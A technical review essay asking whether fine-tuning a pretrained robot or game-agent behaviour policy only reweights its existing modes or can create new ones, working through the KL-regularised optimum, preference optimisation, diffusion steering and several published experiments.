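# Measuring whether a fine-tuned behaviour policy has left its pretrained distribution

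## What it would mean for a fine-tuned policy to leave its pretrained distribution

A behaviour policy is a trained network that maps what an agent observes to a probability distribution over its actions. Such networks control robot arms, video-game characters and vehicles. Engineers often pretrain them to imitate recorded demonstrations, then fine-tune them towards behaviour that people prefer or that earns a reward. The base policy, π0, is the policy just before the fine-tuning under study, and the fine-tuned policy, π, is the policy just after it.

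Researchers disagree about whether the second stage only changes how often π0's behaviours occur or can also give π behaviours that π0 lacked. They usually ask whether π has "left the pretrained distribution", and part of the disagreement arises because that phrase has at least four meanings.

### From demonstrations to a fine-tuned policy

A robot arm can learn to clear cups from a kitchen table by behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. People guide the arm through the job a few hundred times, gripping the cup sometimes by its left side and sometimes by its right, and a network then learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the observation. With a small number of states and actions, the cloned policy is a table of frequencies. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) defines the policy's probability of action a in state s as the number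 of times the demonstrator took a in s, divided by the number of visits to s. In a state that the demonstrations never reached, every action gets equal probability. A real robot works from camera images and rarely meets the same state twice, so its network has to interpolate, and the data do not determine what it does in states that the demonstrations missed.

Many current robot policies are diffusion or flow policies, which turn random noise into an action through many small steps. Some draws of noise end in a left-hand grip and others in a right-hand grip, so one network can represent both. But finding the exact probability of a given action takes a lot of computation or is impossible.

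In preference fine-tuning, people, or a rule standing in for them, compare recorded runs of the policy and mark the better one. One method then trains a reward model, a second network that learns to score runs in line with those comparisons. Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, working with the console game *Bleeding Edge*, where players run from a starting point to one of three jump pads. They trained an agent to imitate 9,875 hours of human play, fine-tuned it on 300 selected successful runs, and generated comparisons that favoured one pad. Their reward model r sets the probability that run A beats run B at σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring runs more probable by trial and error, then trained the agent to reach the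 left pad consistently.

The other approach does not use a reward model. Direct preference optimisation adjusts the policy itself so that the preferred run gains probability relative to the rejected one, and *RoDiF* (2026) fine-tunes diffusion policies directly from preferences on the ground that this is simpler. Such methods usually still need feedback in pairs, as *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026) points out, but *PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) only needs the user to pick the best runs from a batch. The policy learns to generate similar runs when a tag is present, and at run time the method amplifies the difference between tagged and untagged output. The process then repeats with a new batch.

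When training has several stages, "the base policy" can be ambiguous. For the reinforcement learning of Jelley and colleagues, it is the agent already tuned on 300 runs, not the one cloned from 9,875 hours of play. For a method that works in rounds, it could be the original policy or the policy from the previous round. Even if each round stays close to the one before, ten rounds together might produce behaviour that the original policy never produced.

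### Rollouts, modes, support and visitation

A rollout is one run of a policy in its environment, recorded as a trajectory τ of states and actions. The probability of τ is the probability of the starting state multiplied, at every step, by the policy's probability of the action taken and the environment's probability of the next state.

A mode is a distinct way of behaving to which a policy gives appreciable probability. The left grip and the right grip are two modes of the cup-clearing arm. In *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026) observe that the statistical definition of a mode, a local peak of the probability density over actions, is impractical for diffusion and flow policies because nobody can write down their densities. They also give a reason to look for modes in whole trajectories rather than single actions.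 An arm with more joints than it needs can move them in many ways that carry the hand along nearly the same path, so many different actions amount to one behaviour.

The support of a policy is the set of behaviours to which it gives non-zero probability. Taken literally, this definition is often useless. For example, the game agent of Jelley and colleagues gives every button a non-zero probability at each press, so its support includes every possible sequence of presses. Effective support therefore counts only behaviours above a stated threshold. Rho and colleagues define it as the set of trajectories whose probability density is at least some small ε.

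The visitation distribution, or occupancy measure, describes how often a policy visits each state or state-action pair when run in its environment. For the cup-clearing arm, for instance, it would give the share of time the gripper spends to the left of the cup.

### The mode-selection claim and why it matters

The mode-selection claim is that fine-tuning changes only how often the base policy's existing modes occur and adds no new ones. To make this exact, we sort all possible trajectories into modes, write P0(m) and P(m) for the probabilities that a rollout of the base policy π0 and of the fine-tuned policy π falls in mode m, and fix a threshold ε. The claim is then that every mode with P(m) ≥ ε already had P0(m) ≥ ε. Fine-tuning may shift probability among the existing modes in any way, and may even eliminate some. It may also produce new trajectories within them. For example, a grip two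 millimetres lower than any before it is a new trajectory in an existing mode if the sorting groups it with the earlier grips.

If the claim holds, an inspector can study π0 once, list its modes, and know that no policy fine-tuned from it will do anything off the list. But this guarantee requires the list to be complete. An inspector who watches 1,000 rollouts has about a 90% chance of missing a mode that occurs once in 10,000, and fine-tuning could still make that mode the usual behaviour.

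If the claim fails, an inspector misses something even after watching for long enough. In Rho and colleagues' experiment, an arm carrying a cube lifted it to 10.7 cm before fine-tuning and to 19.8 cm after three rounds of 50 labelled runs, high enough to clear an obstacle. An inspector who had based a safety envelope on the base policy's measured lifts would have set it too low. Rho and colleagues note that a wanted behaviour like this may never appear in the first batch of rollouts, and the same is true of an unwanted one.

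If fine-tuning can only select among behaviours the pretrained policy already has, it cannot add what pretraining left out, and the remedy is better pretraining. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues construct small decision problems in which, unless there are many demonstrations, plain cloning at least half the time produces a policy whose support contains no near-optimal policy. More rollouts of the cloned policy then cannot reveal what is missing. The result applies when fine-tuning learns from the base policy's rollouts and that policy gives unseen actions a probability of exactly zero, which a neural network seldom does.

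### Four things "the pretrained distribution" can refer to

In the most literal sense, the pretrained distribution is the demonstration data, meaning the cups that people picked up and the ways they picked them up. Longhini and colleagues use this sense when they write that a cloned policy's behaviour "remains limited by the support of the demonstration dataset".

A second candidate is the base policy's action probabilities in a given state. π0 returns a distribution over actions wherever the arm is and whether or not the cup is upright, so these probabilities are defined even for states that no demonstration contains and that π0 itself would never reach.

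"Pretrained distribution" can also mean the base policy's own rollouts, which differ from the training data because errors accumulate. The survey *Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a block-stacking robot whose slightly misaligned early grasps lead it into states nobody demonstrated, where it fails. Jelley and colleagues' first cloned agent reached any jump pad in only 56% of 1,000 runs, which they attribute to differences between the recorded games and the live one. A sequence of actions can also be rare in rollouts even when each action is fairly likely. If a task requires ten choices in a row and π0 gives the needed option a probability of 0.2 each time, no single step looks unusual, but π0 will produce the whole sequence only about once in ten million attempts.

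The last case is what the base policy can do when it is sampled differently. Steering means choosing the noise fed to a frozen diffusion or flow policy so that it produces a desired action from among those it can already produce. Cloning fits the policy to the demonstrator only for noise drawn from a standard Gaussian. Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* that the actions need not match the demonstrations when the noise is chosen another way. In *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026) replaced the random draws with one fixed, well-chosen noise vector and raised a frozen policy's success at picking up a simulated cube from 38.5% to 96%. On a real arm that normally succeeded 80% of the time, their search also found a vector that reduced success to 2 out of 50 attempts.

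Steering can also act on the steps that turn noise into action. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) adds a small push at each of these steps, which raised a frozen policy's score from 5.3% to 20.6% on a set of hard simulated tasks. In the paper's analysis, an action that has zero probability under the policy still has zero probability after the push. Strictly speaking, then, steering can't reach actions outside the base policy's support. It can still reach well outside the policy's effective support, because ordinary sampling may almost never draw the noise that produces the wanted action.

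A behaviour can lie outside one of these and inside another. Patil and colleagues show this with a simulated arm that must cross a finish line without touching three rows of obstacles. The demonstrations contain two routes. The policy cloned from them, run in the ordinary way, also takes other routes, including one with no support in the demonstrations. If fine-tuning made that route the usual one, π would have left the pretrained distribution as measured against the data, but not as measured against π0's rollouts, which already included it. The example is also evidence against a literal reading of the remark by Longhini and colleagues, because cloning had already produced behaviour outside the data before any fine-tuning.

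### Losing behaviours and gaining them

"Leaving the distribution" also covers two different events: π can lose a mode that π0 had, or gain a mode that π0 lacked. Either can happen without the other, and only a gain contradicts the mode-selection claim.

The loss of pretrained behaviours is well documented. Longhini and colleagues say that reinforcement learning often concentrates probability on a few reward-maximising behaviours, and *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (2026) reports that learned steering can do the same even when the policy's weights are frozen. A loss may not be visible in the overall totals. After tuning on the 300 selected runs, the game agent of Jelley and colleagues used all three pads fairly evenly, but only 1% of its runs to the right-hand pad began from the starting points on the right. Reinforcement learning towards that pad then stalled at about 40% success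 until they added another training stage.

Gains are harder to establish, because a rare mode that has become common looks much like a new mode. In *Guided Discovery of New Behaviors using Diffusion Policies*, Yu, Sanokowski and Khadiv (2026) score each sampled action sequence by its distance from ordinary samples of the base policy. They call sequences between the 90th and 98.5th percentiles rare, and those beyond the 98.5th out of distribution. This rule classifies about 1% of the base policy's ordinary samples as out of distribution. Any such threshold will misclassify some of π0's behaviour.

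Total variation and KL divergence, two standard measures of how far apart distributions are, respond differently to losing a behaviour and gaining one. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and it ranges from 0 to 1. The KL divergence, KL(P||Q), is the average under P of log P/Q. It is zero when the distributions agree, and its value can change when P and Q are swapped. As an example, suppose the cup-clearing arm starts out using its two grips equally often, and that one fine-tuned policy has lost the right-hand grip while another has gained a grip from above.

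| Policy | Left | Right | From above | Total variation from π0 | KL(π\|\|π0) | KL(π0\|\|π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy π0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| π after a loss | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | infinite |
| π after a gain | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.05 | 0.05 | infinite | 0.05 |

The policy that does nothing new is ten times as far from the pretrained policy in total variation as the policy that does something new. KL(fine-tuned ‖ pretrained) is infinite for the policy that gains a behaviour, and KL(pretrained ‖ fine-tuned) is infinite for the policy that loses one.

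### Three views and four measurements

On the selection view, fine-tuning reweights what pretraining supplied. *From Prior to Pro* (Sun and Song, 2026) calls this "distribution contraction". Theory supports this view because the optimum of a common fine-tuning objective, which penalises distance from π0, is a reweighted π0. On the new-behaviour view, fine-tuning can teach a policy behaviours that its base version would practically never produce. Evidence for this comes from Rho and colleagues and from *DIA* (Sohal, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which reports fine-tuned policies that combine demonstrated subtasks into successful sequences that other fine-tuning methods failed to find. On a third view, the question has no answer until someone specifies the referent, the threshold and the rule for sorting trajectories into modes.

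Researchers use four kinds of measurement in this dispute. The first is the likelihood of π's behaviour under the pretrained policy π0. The second is state-action coverage, which shows whether π reaches state-action pairs that are absent from π0's rollouts or from the data. The third is the divergence between the two policies' visitation distributions, which measures how far the overall pattern of visits has moved. For the fourth, researchers cluster the trajectories of both policies into strategies and check whether any cluster contains rollouts of π but none of π0.

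## The case that fine-tuning selects behaviours the policy already had

Much reward fine-tuning maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from π0. The selection view starts from the fact that the policy that exactly maximises this objective is π0 with its trajectories reweighted, so it produces no trajectory that π0 could not. Real training never reaches the exact maximum and sometimes omits the penalty, but experiments with game agents and robot arms suggest that it often has much the same effect.

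### The optimum is a reweighted base policy

Write π(τ) for the probability that a rollout of π follows the trajectory τ, r(τ) for the reward of that trajectory, and β for the strength of the penalty. The objective is

J(π) = Σ π(τ) r(τ) − β Σ π(τ) log [π(τ)/π0(τ)],

where both sums run over all trajectories and the second sum is KL(π||π0). If the environment is deterministic and every run starts in the same state, the actions alone determine the trajectory. A policy that can take account of the run so far can then realise any distribution over the possible trajectories, so maximising J means choosing the numbers π(τ), which must add up to 1.

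The appendix of *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) works through this maximisation for a model that produces a single output, and the steps are the same for trajectories. A multiplier λ enforces the constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to π(τ) to zero gives

r(τ) − β (log [π(τ)/π0(τ)] + 1) + λ = 0,

and solving for π(τ) gives the optimum

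π\*(τ) = π0(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each trajectory keeps its base probability, multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward. A trajectory with probability zero under π0 therefore still has probability zero, however much reward it would earn.

The argument holds even if training does not reach the optimum. For any policy π within π0's support, *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the exact gap between π's score and the best possible score as β times KL(π||π\*). Any improvement in the score therefore reduces π's KL divergence from the reweighted base policy, π\*. Outside the support, the penalty is infinite, so no finite reward can offset it.

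If runs begin in different states, the formula holds for each starting state separately, because a policy cannot choose where it starts. If the environment is random during a run, the formula changes, because reweighting whole trajectories would require making lucky outcomes more frequent, which no policy can do. The optimal policy instead multiplies π0's probability for each action by an exponential of the best penalised score achievable after it. The conclusion still holds, because any action with zero probability under π0 keeps zero probability.

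Direct preference optimisation has the same optimum in theory. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who worked with language models, rearranged the formula to express the reward through the policy: r(τ) = β log [π\*(τ)/π0(τ)] + β log Z. The preference model σ(r(A) − r(B)) uses only the difference between two rewards, so the unknown Z cancels. The predicted probability that A wins becomes

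σ(β log [π(A)/π0(A)] − β log [π(B)/π0(B)]),

and the method adjusts π until these predictions fit the recorded comparisons. A policy that fits them perfectly is the optimum for the reward that the comparisons imply. This equivalence assumes that people's preferences follow the model and that there are enough comparisons to determine the reward of every run. With a limited set of pairs, the fit puts no direct constraint on runs that nobody compared.

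### How far reweighting can go

Suppose every trajectory in one mode earns a reward of 1 and every other trajectory earns 0. If π0 produces the mode with probability p, the optimal policy produces it with probability p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p). The factor e^(1/β) is about 55 at β = 0.25 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

| Base rate of the rewarded mode | Rate at the optimum, β = 0.25 | Rate at the optimum, β = 0.1 |
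|---|---|---|
| 25% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 36% | 99.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 69% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row shows the selection view in its purest form. In the row above it, a mode that an inspector would probably miss in 1,000 rollouts of π0 becomes the usual behaviour at β = 0.1. With a threshold ε of 1%, the optimum violates the mode-selection claim, because the mode's probability is below ε before fine-tuning and above it afterwards.

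A weaker guarantee still holds when all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Z is then at least 1, so no mode's share of runs can grow by more than a factor of e^(1/β). At β = 0.25, a mode that makes up 1% of runs at the optimum must have made up at least 0.018% of π0's runs, or about one in 5,500. Roughly 16,000 rollouts of π0 would give a 95% chance of seeing it. At β = 0.1, the same chance would require between six and seven million rollouts. The usefulness of the selection view to an inspector therefore depends heavily on β.

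The formula also explains why fine-tuned policies often lose variety. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out that two outputs with equal reward keep the ratio they had under the base policy. If two grips both earn a reward of 1 and π0 uses them in 30% and 1% of runs, the optimum still uses the first thirty times as often as the second, and lowering β does not change this. Differences in reward, however, change the ratio exponentially. At β = 0.25, a reward advantage of only 0.5 multiplies a grip's odds relative to the other by about seven.

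Some fine-tuning uses no KL penalty, so there is no bound on how much a mode can grow. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward by itself pushes probability onto a few outcomes, and that a KL term only opposes that pressure. Without the term, the case for selection has to rest on where the training data come from. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of runs that happened and were rewarded. A behaviour that never occurs in the policy's own rollouts is never rewarded, so training does not directly make it more likely. This argument is weaker than the bound, because a network can still generalise from one situation to another.

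### One exit out of three

Jelley and colleagues' game experiment, which they designed around selection, is the clearest early example of this view for behaviour policies. They wanted an agent that always used the same one of the three jump pads in *Bleeding Edge*. Random play never reached a pad, so learning the task from scratch was hardly practical, but the cloned agent already reached all three. Tuning it on 300 selected runs raised its success at reaching any pad from 56% to 89%.

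Jelley and colleagues then used a simple rule to rank 1,000 of this agent's rollouts. Reaching the chosen pad ranked above reaching another pad, reaching any pad ranked above reaching none, and shorter runs ranked above longer ones. They trained a reward model on these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to adjust only the final part of the network over 9,600 more episodes, about a day of game time. They also tried a KL penalty and found it unnecessary, probably because most of the network stayed fixed.

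Training with any of the reward models tested, including those trained on only 100 comparisons, brought the agent consistently to the left pad. The right pad looked equally easy to reach, but training towards it stalled at a success rate near 40% because the agent almost never reached it when it started on the right. Episodes start at one of four points, and half of them start on the right-hand side, but those accounted for only 1% of the tuned agent's successful runs to the right pad. A single starting point at the bottom left accounted for 84%.

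By rough arithmetic, the agent had very few successes to learn from when it began on the right. If about 30% of all its runs ended at the right pad, then it went there in only 0.6% of the runs that began on the right. At that rate, 9,600 episodes would contain about 30 such successes. The stall near 40% is also close to the success rate of an agent that had mastered the left-hand starting points and failed from the others. Selection depended on the success rate from each starting point, not on the overall base rate of 30%, which looks ample.

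Jelley and colleagues checked this explanation by training the original cloned agent, whose runs were more varied but succeeded less often, with the same reward models. It improved more evenly across the two pads, but more slowly and to a lower final success rate. The selection view predicts this result if the variety of early rollouts determines what training can amplify.

Their remedy for the tuned agent fits this view less well. Before reinforcement learning, they had the agent imitate the best-scoring 20% of the ranked rollouts, and it then learned to reach the right pad reliably within the same budget. But if only one successful run in a hundred began on the right, those 200 rollouts would have included about two that showed how to reach the pad from that side. The network probably applied some of what it had learned from the other starting points. The agent still moved towards a familiar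 exit, but it did more than copy runs it had already made.

The same experiment shows how inherited behaviour can look new. Tuned agents sometimes missed a pad, hit the wall behind it, then turned round and reached the pad. None of the 300 tuning runs contained such a recovery, and agents trained on those runs alone kept walking into the wall. Jelley and colleagues report this only as an anecdote, but the most likely source of the recovery is the much larger set of human games.

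In *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned agents on 50 fixed combinations of layout and instruction in BabyAI, a grid world of rooms, keys and locked doors. On tasks that involve going to a named object, REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, raised average success from 34% to 73%. But when each agent had many attempts at each combination, the fine-tuned agents solved fewer combinations than the pretrained one. PPO, another standard algorithm, also reduced the number solved. Training made the agents succeed reliably on some combinations, but they stopped solving others that the pretrained agent had solved only occasionally.

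Such a count cannot rule out gains, since an agent might solve two new combinations while losing five. The narrowing is not inevitable, either. Hamid and colleagues also trained a version of PPO that rewards sets of runs for being successful and varied, and it matched or beat the pretrained agent at almost every number of attempts.

### Contraction in robot manipulation

Sun and Song treat selection as a principle for designing the training method. They argue that when robot trials are expensive, the base policy should already cover workable actions, and reinforcement learning should narrow behaviour within that policy's support. Their method, DICE-RL, keeps the base policy, π0, frozen. For each draw of noise, π0 proposes a short sequence of actions, and a small second network adds a correction. A critic, a network that estimates future reward, then picks the best of several corrected proposals.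 During training, a penalty on the size of the correction keeps the policy near π0.

On Tool Hang, a long, high-precision simulated assembly task, DICE-RL raised the success rate from 45% to over 90% in roughly 2,000 episodes, starting from a policy cloned from 50 demonstrations. Two rival methods that also learn corrections, but without a strong constraint to stay close to π0, did well on easier tasks and collapsed on the long ones. Sun and Song suggest that these methods explored too freely. If so, staying close to π0 is useful in practice even where it isn't mathematically necessary.

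To find out what makes a base policy easy to improve, the experiments measured good-mode coverage, the share of the policy's proposals that are good. At each state in the demonstrations, π0 generated several proposals and the critic scored them. A proposal counted as good if its score reached a set fraction of the return estimated for that state. Coverage fell as cloning went on, and fine-tuning worked best from intermediate checkpoints. But coverage alone did not determine how much fine-tuning helped. On the Transport task, demonstrations from a mixed group of people gave higher coverage than demonstrations from proficient operators, but the resulting policy failed in more varied ways and fine-tuning improved it less.

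Sun and Song then looked for contraction in the fine-tuned policy. They compared the entropy of its actions (how spread out they are) with that of π0's actions, again using demonstration states. Entropy fell most where the critic's estimate of value rose most. In one Tool Hang rollout, entropy fell around the moment of insertion, while the actions stayed comparatively varied as the arm moved through free space. Sun and Song also started pairs of rollouts from nearby states and tracked the squared distance between the two rollouts, divided by its initial value. Pairs run by the fine-tuned policy generally stayed closer together than pairs run by π0 or pairs of expert demonstrations.

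These results are good evidence that the fine-tuned policy π acts more precisely, but they provide little evidence about whether π0 already had the behaviour that π settled on. Suppose that in some state π0's action follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that after fine-tuning the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 0.1. Entropy has fallen by about 2.3 nats, yet π now takes actions that π0 would almost never take. The distance between paired rollouts has a similar weakness, because it compares two runs of the same policy, and both could converge on a route that π0 never used.

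Good-mode coverage and the change in entropy both use states from the demonstrations as anchors, so neither can detect whether fine-tuning leads the robot through states that no demonstration contains.

DICE-RL can also produce actions that π0 would not propose, because it adds corrections to π0's proposed actions. Sun and Song acknowledge that such corrections "can extend behavior beyond the base policy when needed". Their method switches off the penalty when the critic rates the corrected action at least as highly as the original and past returns support that rating. Switching it off helped most on Transport and Tool Hang, the hardest tasks, so part of the success there came from letting the policy depart from π0's proposals. Many of these departures may be tiny adjustments within an existing mode, such as a slightly different angle of insertion. Sun and Song did not sort the trajectories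 into modes, so their experiments don't show how many went further than that.

### When cloning leaves out the demonstrator's actions

If fine-tuning mostly selects among existing behaviours, it matters whether π0 can already produce every action the demonstrator would take. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues formalise this as demonstrator action coverage. A policy satisfies this condition with parameter γ if, in every state, it gives each action at least γ times the probability the demonstrator gives it. At γ = 0.1, the policy may need ten times as many attempts as the demonstrator to produce a particular action.

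Plain cloning can fail the condition for every positive γ. Suppose a demonstrator uses an action in 5% of visits to a state, and the data contain 20 visits. The action then has a 36% chance of never appearing, in which case the cloned policy gives it probability zero. If success depends on that action, fine-tuning on the policy's rollouts cannot match the demonstrator.

Adding a little randomness to the policy in every state would restore coverage, but it would also disturb the policy where the demonstrations were clear. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues show that preserving cloning's performance guarantee can require keeping this noise very small. Their alternative, posterior behavioural cloning, widens the policy in states with little data. The simplest version adds one to the count of every action in a visited state. With four possible actions, an action that never appeared gets a probability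 of 1/24, or about 4%, after 20 visits, but only 0.05% after 2,000. Mixing a small share of this wider policy into the cloned one preserves the guarantee and gives a γ of roughly 1/(A + H), where A is the number of actions and H the number of steps in a run.

For robots, whose actions are continuous, the researchers trained a group of networks on resampled versions of the demonstrations and treated disagreement among the networks as a sign of sparse data. They then trained a wider policy on demonstrated actions with noise added in proportion to that disagreement. On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, the cloned policy and the wider policy initially had average success rates of 22% and 24%. The researchers trained a value function on 2,000 rollouts and used it to choose the best of several sampled actions at each step. This raised the cloned policy's success rate to 36% and the wider policy's to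 63%. On a real arm putting toy corn in a pot, the same kind of selection increased the cloned policy's successes in 20 attempts from 3 to 5, and the wider policy's from 7 to 13.

The wider policy might have helped by collecting more informative rollouts or by providing better actions to choose from. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues tested these explanations separately on a simulated lifting task. When the cloned policy collected the rollouts and the wider policy supplied the actions at test time, the success rate was 83%. With the roles reversed, it was 29%, lower than the 68% achieved when the cloned policy did both. The benefit therefore came from the range of actions available to choose from.

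Choosing the best of several samples can only select actions the policy already produces, so this experiment cannot show that other kinds of fine-tuning have the same limit. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues also tried DPPO, which changes the policy's weights and does not confine it to actions that π0 would sample. On the simulated task Square, DPPO needed about half as many samples to reach 75% success when it started from the wider policy as when it started from the cloned one. The base policy's range still affected how quickly training succeeded, but slower training is much weaker evidence for the selection view than training that never succeeds.

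## The case that fine-tuning produces behaviours the policy lacked

The reweighting formula describes the optimum of one objective, reward minus a KL penalty towards π0. Much practical training departs from that objective, for example by dropping the penalty, adding corrections to the policy's actions, or using a preference loss that leaves most of the distribution unconstrained. Each departure can let fine-tuning produce behaviour that π0 lacked, and researchers have reported robots that seem to have learned such behaviour.

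### Pushing the can instead of grasping it

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025) report the most striking case in *SimpleVLA-RL*. They trained a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. In one simulated task, the robot has to move a can to a pot. The model first learned to imitate 1,000 demonstrations, and in all of them the robot grasps the can, carries it and puts it down. After reinforcement learning, the model pushed the can to the pot without picking it up. Li and colleagues call this "pushcut", short for a push-driven shortcut. The same thing happened in tasks where the robot has to place one object to the left or right of another.

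Li and colleagues compared the fine-tuned policy with the demonstrations, not with π0, and did not draw many samples from the cloned policy to look for pushes. The cloned policy completed the can task in only 28% of tests, and a robot that misjudges a grasp can easily nudge the can along. The model had also trained on large collections of robot data before it saw the 1,000 demonstrations, and some of that data may have contained pushing. The abstract's claim of "unseen patterns beyond those seen in previous training process" therefore goes further than the evidence.

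The conference version of the paper (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows the pushes in still images but does not count them, so it is unclear whether pushing became the usual method or an occasional one. The standard tests would not have settled what π0 could do either, because they use greedy sampling, in which the policy always takes its most probable action. A push that π0 would choose one time in twenty might never appear.

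The training reward favoured this kind of discovery. It was 1 if the task succeeded and 0 otherwise, so a successful push earned as much as a successful grasp. A reward for each stage, such as a bonus for holding the can, would have favoured grasping over pushing.

The learning algorithm also gives extra weight to rare successes. It makes eight attempts from the same starting scene, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. A lone success among the eight gets about 2.6 times the weight it would get if four had succeeded. If π0 occasionally pushed the can into place from a scene where its grasps usually failed, training would have strongly amplified those pushes.

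Li and colleagues also raised the sampling temperature during training from 1.0 to 1.6, which makes improbable actions more likely. If the policy chooses between two actions with probabilities of 99% and 1%, this change raises the rarer one to about 5.4%. A behaviour that needs the rarer action three times in a row would then occur in about one attempt in 6,500, up from one in a million.

The researchers also let probabilities grow faster. The algorithm stops reinforcing an action once its probability exceeds a set multiple of its probability under the previous policy, and they raised that multiple from 1.2 to 1.28. An action whose probability grew by the full multiple at every update would need about 34 updates to go from 0.1% to 50% under the old limit, and about 25 under the new one. The limit applies to each update separately, so it does not limit how far the policy can move from π0 over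 many updates.

Finally, Li and colleagues removed the KL penalty, partly because it might hold back new behaviours. This matters for pushcut because, at the exact optimum with a penalty, successful pushes and successful grasps from the same start would keep the ratio they had under π0. Without the penalty, pushing could overtake grasping. On another set of tasks, they found similar success rates with and without the penalty, but they did not test whether pushcut depends on removing it.

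None of this rules out the possibility that fine-tuning selects behaviours π0 could already produce. A higher temperature widens the range of behaviours sampled in training, but π0 already gave those behaviours a small probability. The same training achieved nothing when the starting policy never succeeded, which suggests that the training needs some initial successes to amplify.

### Training with a weak penalty or none

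Repeated selection can still move a policy far from its starting distribution. Suppose a policy's action is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and larger numbers earn more reward. After each batch, training keeps the upper half of the samples and moves the mean to their average, leaving the standard deviation unchanged. The mean rises by about 0.8 per round and reaches about 8 after ten rounds. The starting policy, π0, would produce an action of 8 or more less than once in a thousand trillion attempts.

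Each round in this example only selects among things the current policy already does, so the selection view is right about any single round. For any practical threshold, though, it is wrong about the ten rounds together. Rho and colleagues' arm, which lifted its cube almost twice as high after three rounds of feedback, may have changed in this way.

A KL penalty towards the original π0 would stop the drift. If the reward equals the action, the exact optimum is a normal distribution with mean 1/β and the same standard deviation. At β = 1, the mean moves by one standard deviation and stays there however many rounds follow. At β = 0.1, it can move by ten standard deviations, so a weak penalty may allow behaviour that π0 would practically never produce.

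In *FDPP*, Chen, Jha and colleagues (2025) varied the weight of such a penalty while fine-tuning a diffusion policy. The policy had learned the Push-T task, pushing a T-shaped block to a marked position with a round tool, from human demonstrations. The researchers then wanted the tool to stay out of an area in the bottom right of the workspace. A person compared 1,024 pairs of states from the policy's rollouts, and the researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model for reinforcement learning.

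Chen and colleagues penalise an upper bound on the KL divergence, which they can compute by comparing the fine-tuned and pretrained networks at each step from noise to action. At each step, both networks give a normal distribution with the same variance, so the divergence is the squared distance between the two means, divided by twice the variance. The bound is the sum of these divergences over all the steps.

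With a large penalty, the policy's behaviour hardly changed. Reducing the penalty made the policy follow the new preference more closely, but at very small penalty weights it became much worse at pushing the block into position. The learned reward covered only where the tool went, so preserving the original skill depended on the penalty. In two block-stacking tasks, the effect of the penalty was less regular.

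In the main Push-T result, fine-tuning raised the share of runs that avoided the forbidden area from 0% to 100%. (The paper's text describes these figures as the share that entered the area, but that would mean fine-tuning had the opposite of its reported effect.) Success at the original task fell from 98% to 90%. The average run grew from 58 steps to 120 because the tool had to take a longer route.

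This is better evidence for new behaviour than pushcut because it uses π0's own rollouts as the comparison, and none of them avoided the area. But if π0 avoided the area in 3% of runs, a sample of 100 would contain no such runs about one time in twenty.

The new route may also have been a recombination of familiar positions. The reward model gave values near zero to positions π0's rollouts had not visited, and it drew the tool towards the opposite side of the workspace, where some rollouts had been. Fine-tuning may therefore have taught the policy to complete the whole task from positions it had previously only passed through. This counts as a new mode if the rule sorts whole routes, but perhaps not if it sorts individual positions.

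### Adding corrections to the policy's actions

Methods that correct the actions output by a frozen π0, such as Sun and Song's DICE-RL, can go further than steering. They let the robot take any action within the correction's range of one that π0 could output, including actions to which π0 gives zero probability.

Corrections can add up over a run even when the size of each one is limited. If a correction can shift a robot's hand by 2 mm per step, 50 corrections in the same direction can shift it by 10 cm, which might be enough to pass an obstacle on the other side. The actual shift may be smaller, because π0 observes the displaced hand and may propose actions that bring it back. But the displacement can also put π0 in a state it was not trained on, where its proposals are unreliable.

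The argument establishes that such methods can leave π0's support, but it doesn't show how often they reach a new mode.

### Preference losses that fix only a ratio

When people have compared only some of the possible behaviours, many policies can minimise the direct preference optimisation loss, and some of them favour behaviours that nobody compared.

Suppose the cup-clearing arm can grip from the left, from the right or from above. People compare only the left and right grips, and they prefer the left one 76% of the time. With β = 0.5, the loss is lowest when the ratio of left grips to right grips is ten times what it was under π0.

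| Policy | Left | Right | From above | Predicted chance that left beats right | KL(π\|\|π0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy π0 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 50% | 0 |
| π that mostly grips from the left | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 76% | 0.38 |
| π that mostly grips from above | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 76% | 3.80 |

Both fine-tuned policies match the comparisons exactly, so the loss does not distinguish between them. But one grips from above in 89% of runs, though nobody asked for that behaviour. Reinforcement learning with an explicit KL penalty would strongly favour the policy that mostly grips from the left, provided the reward model did not favour the grip from above.

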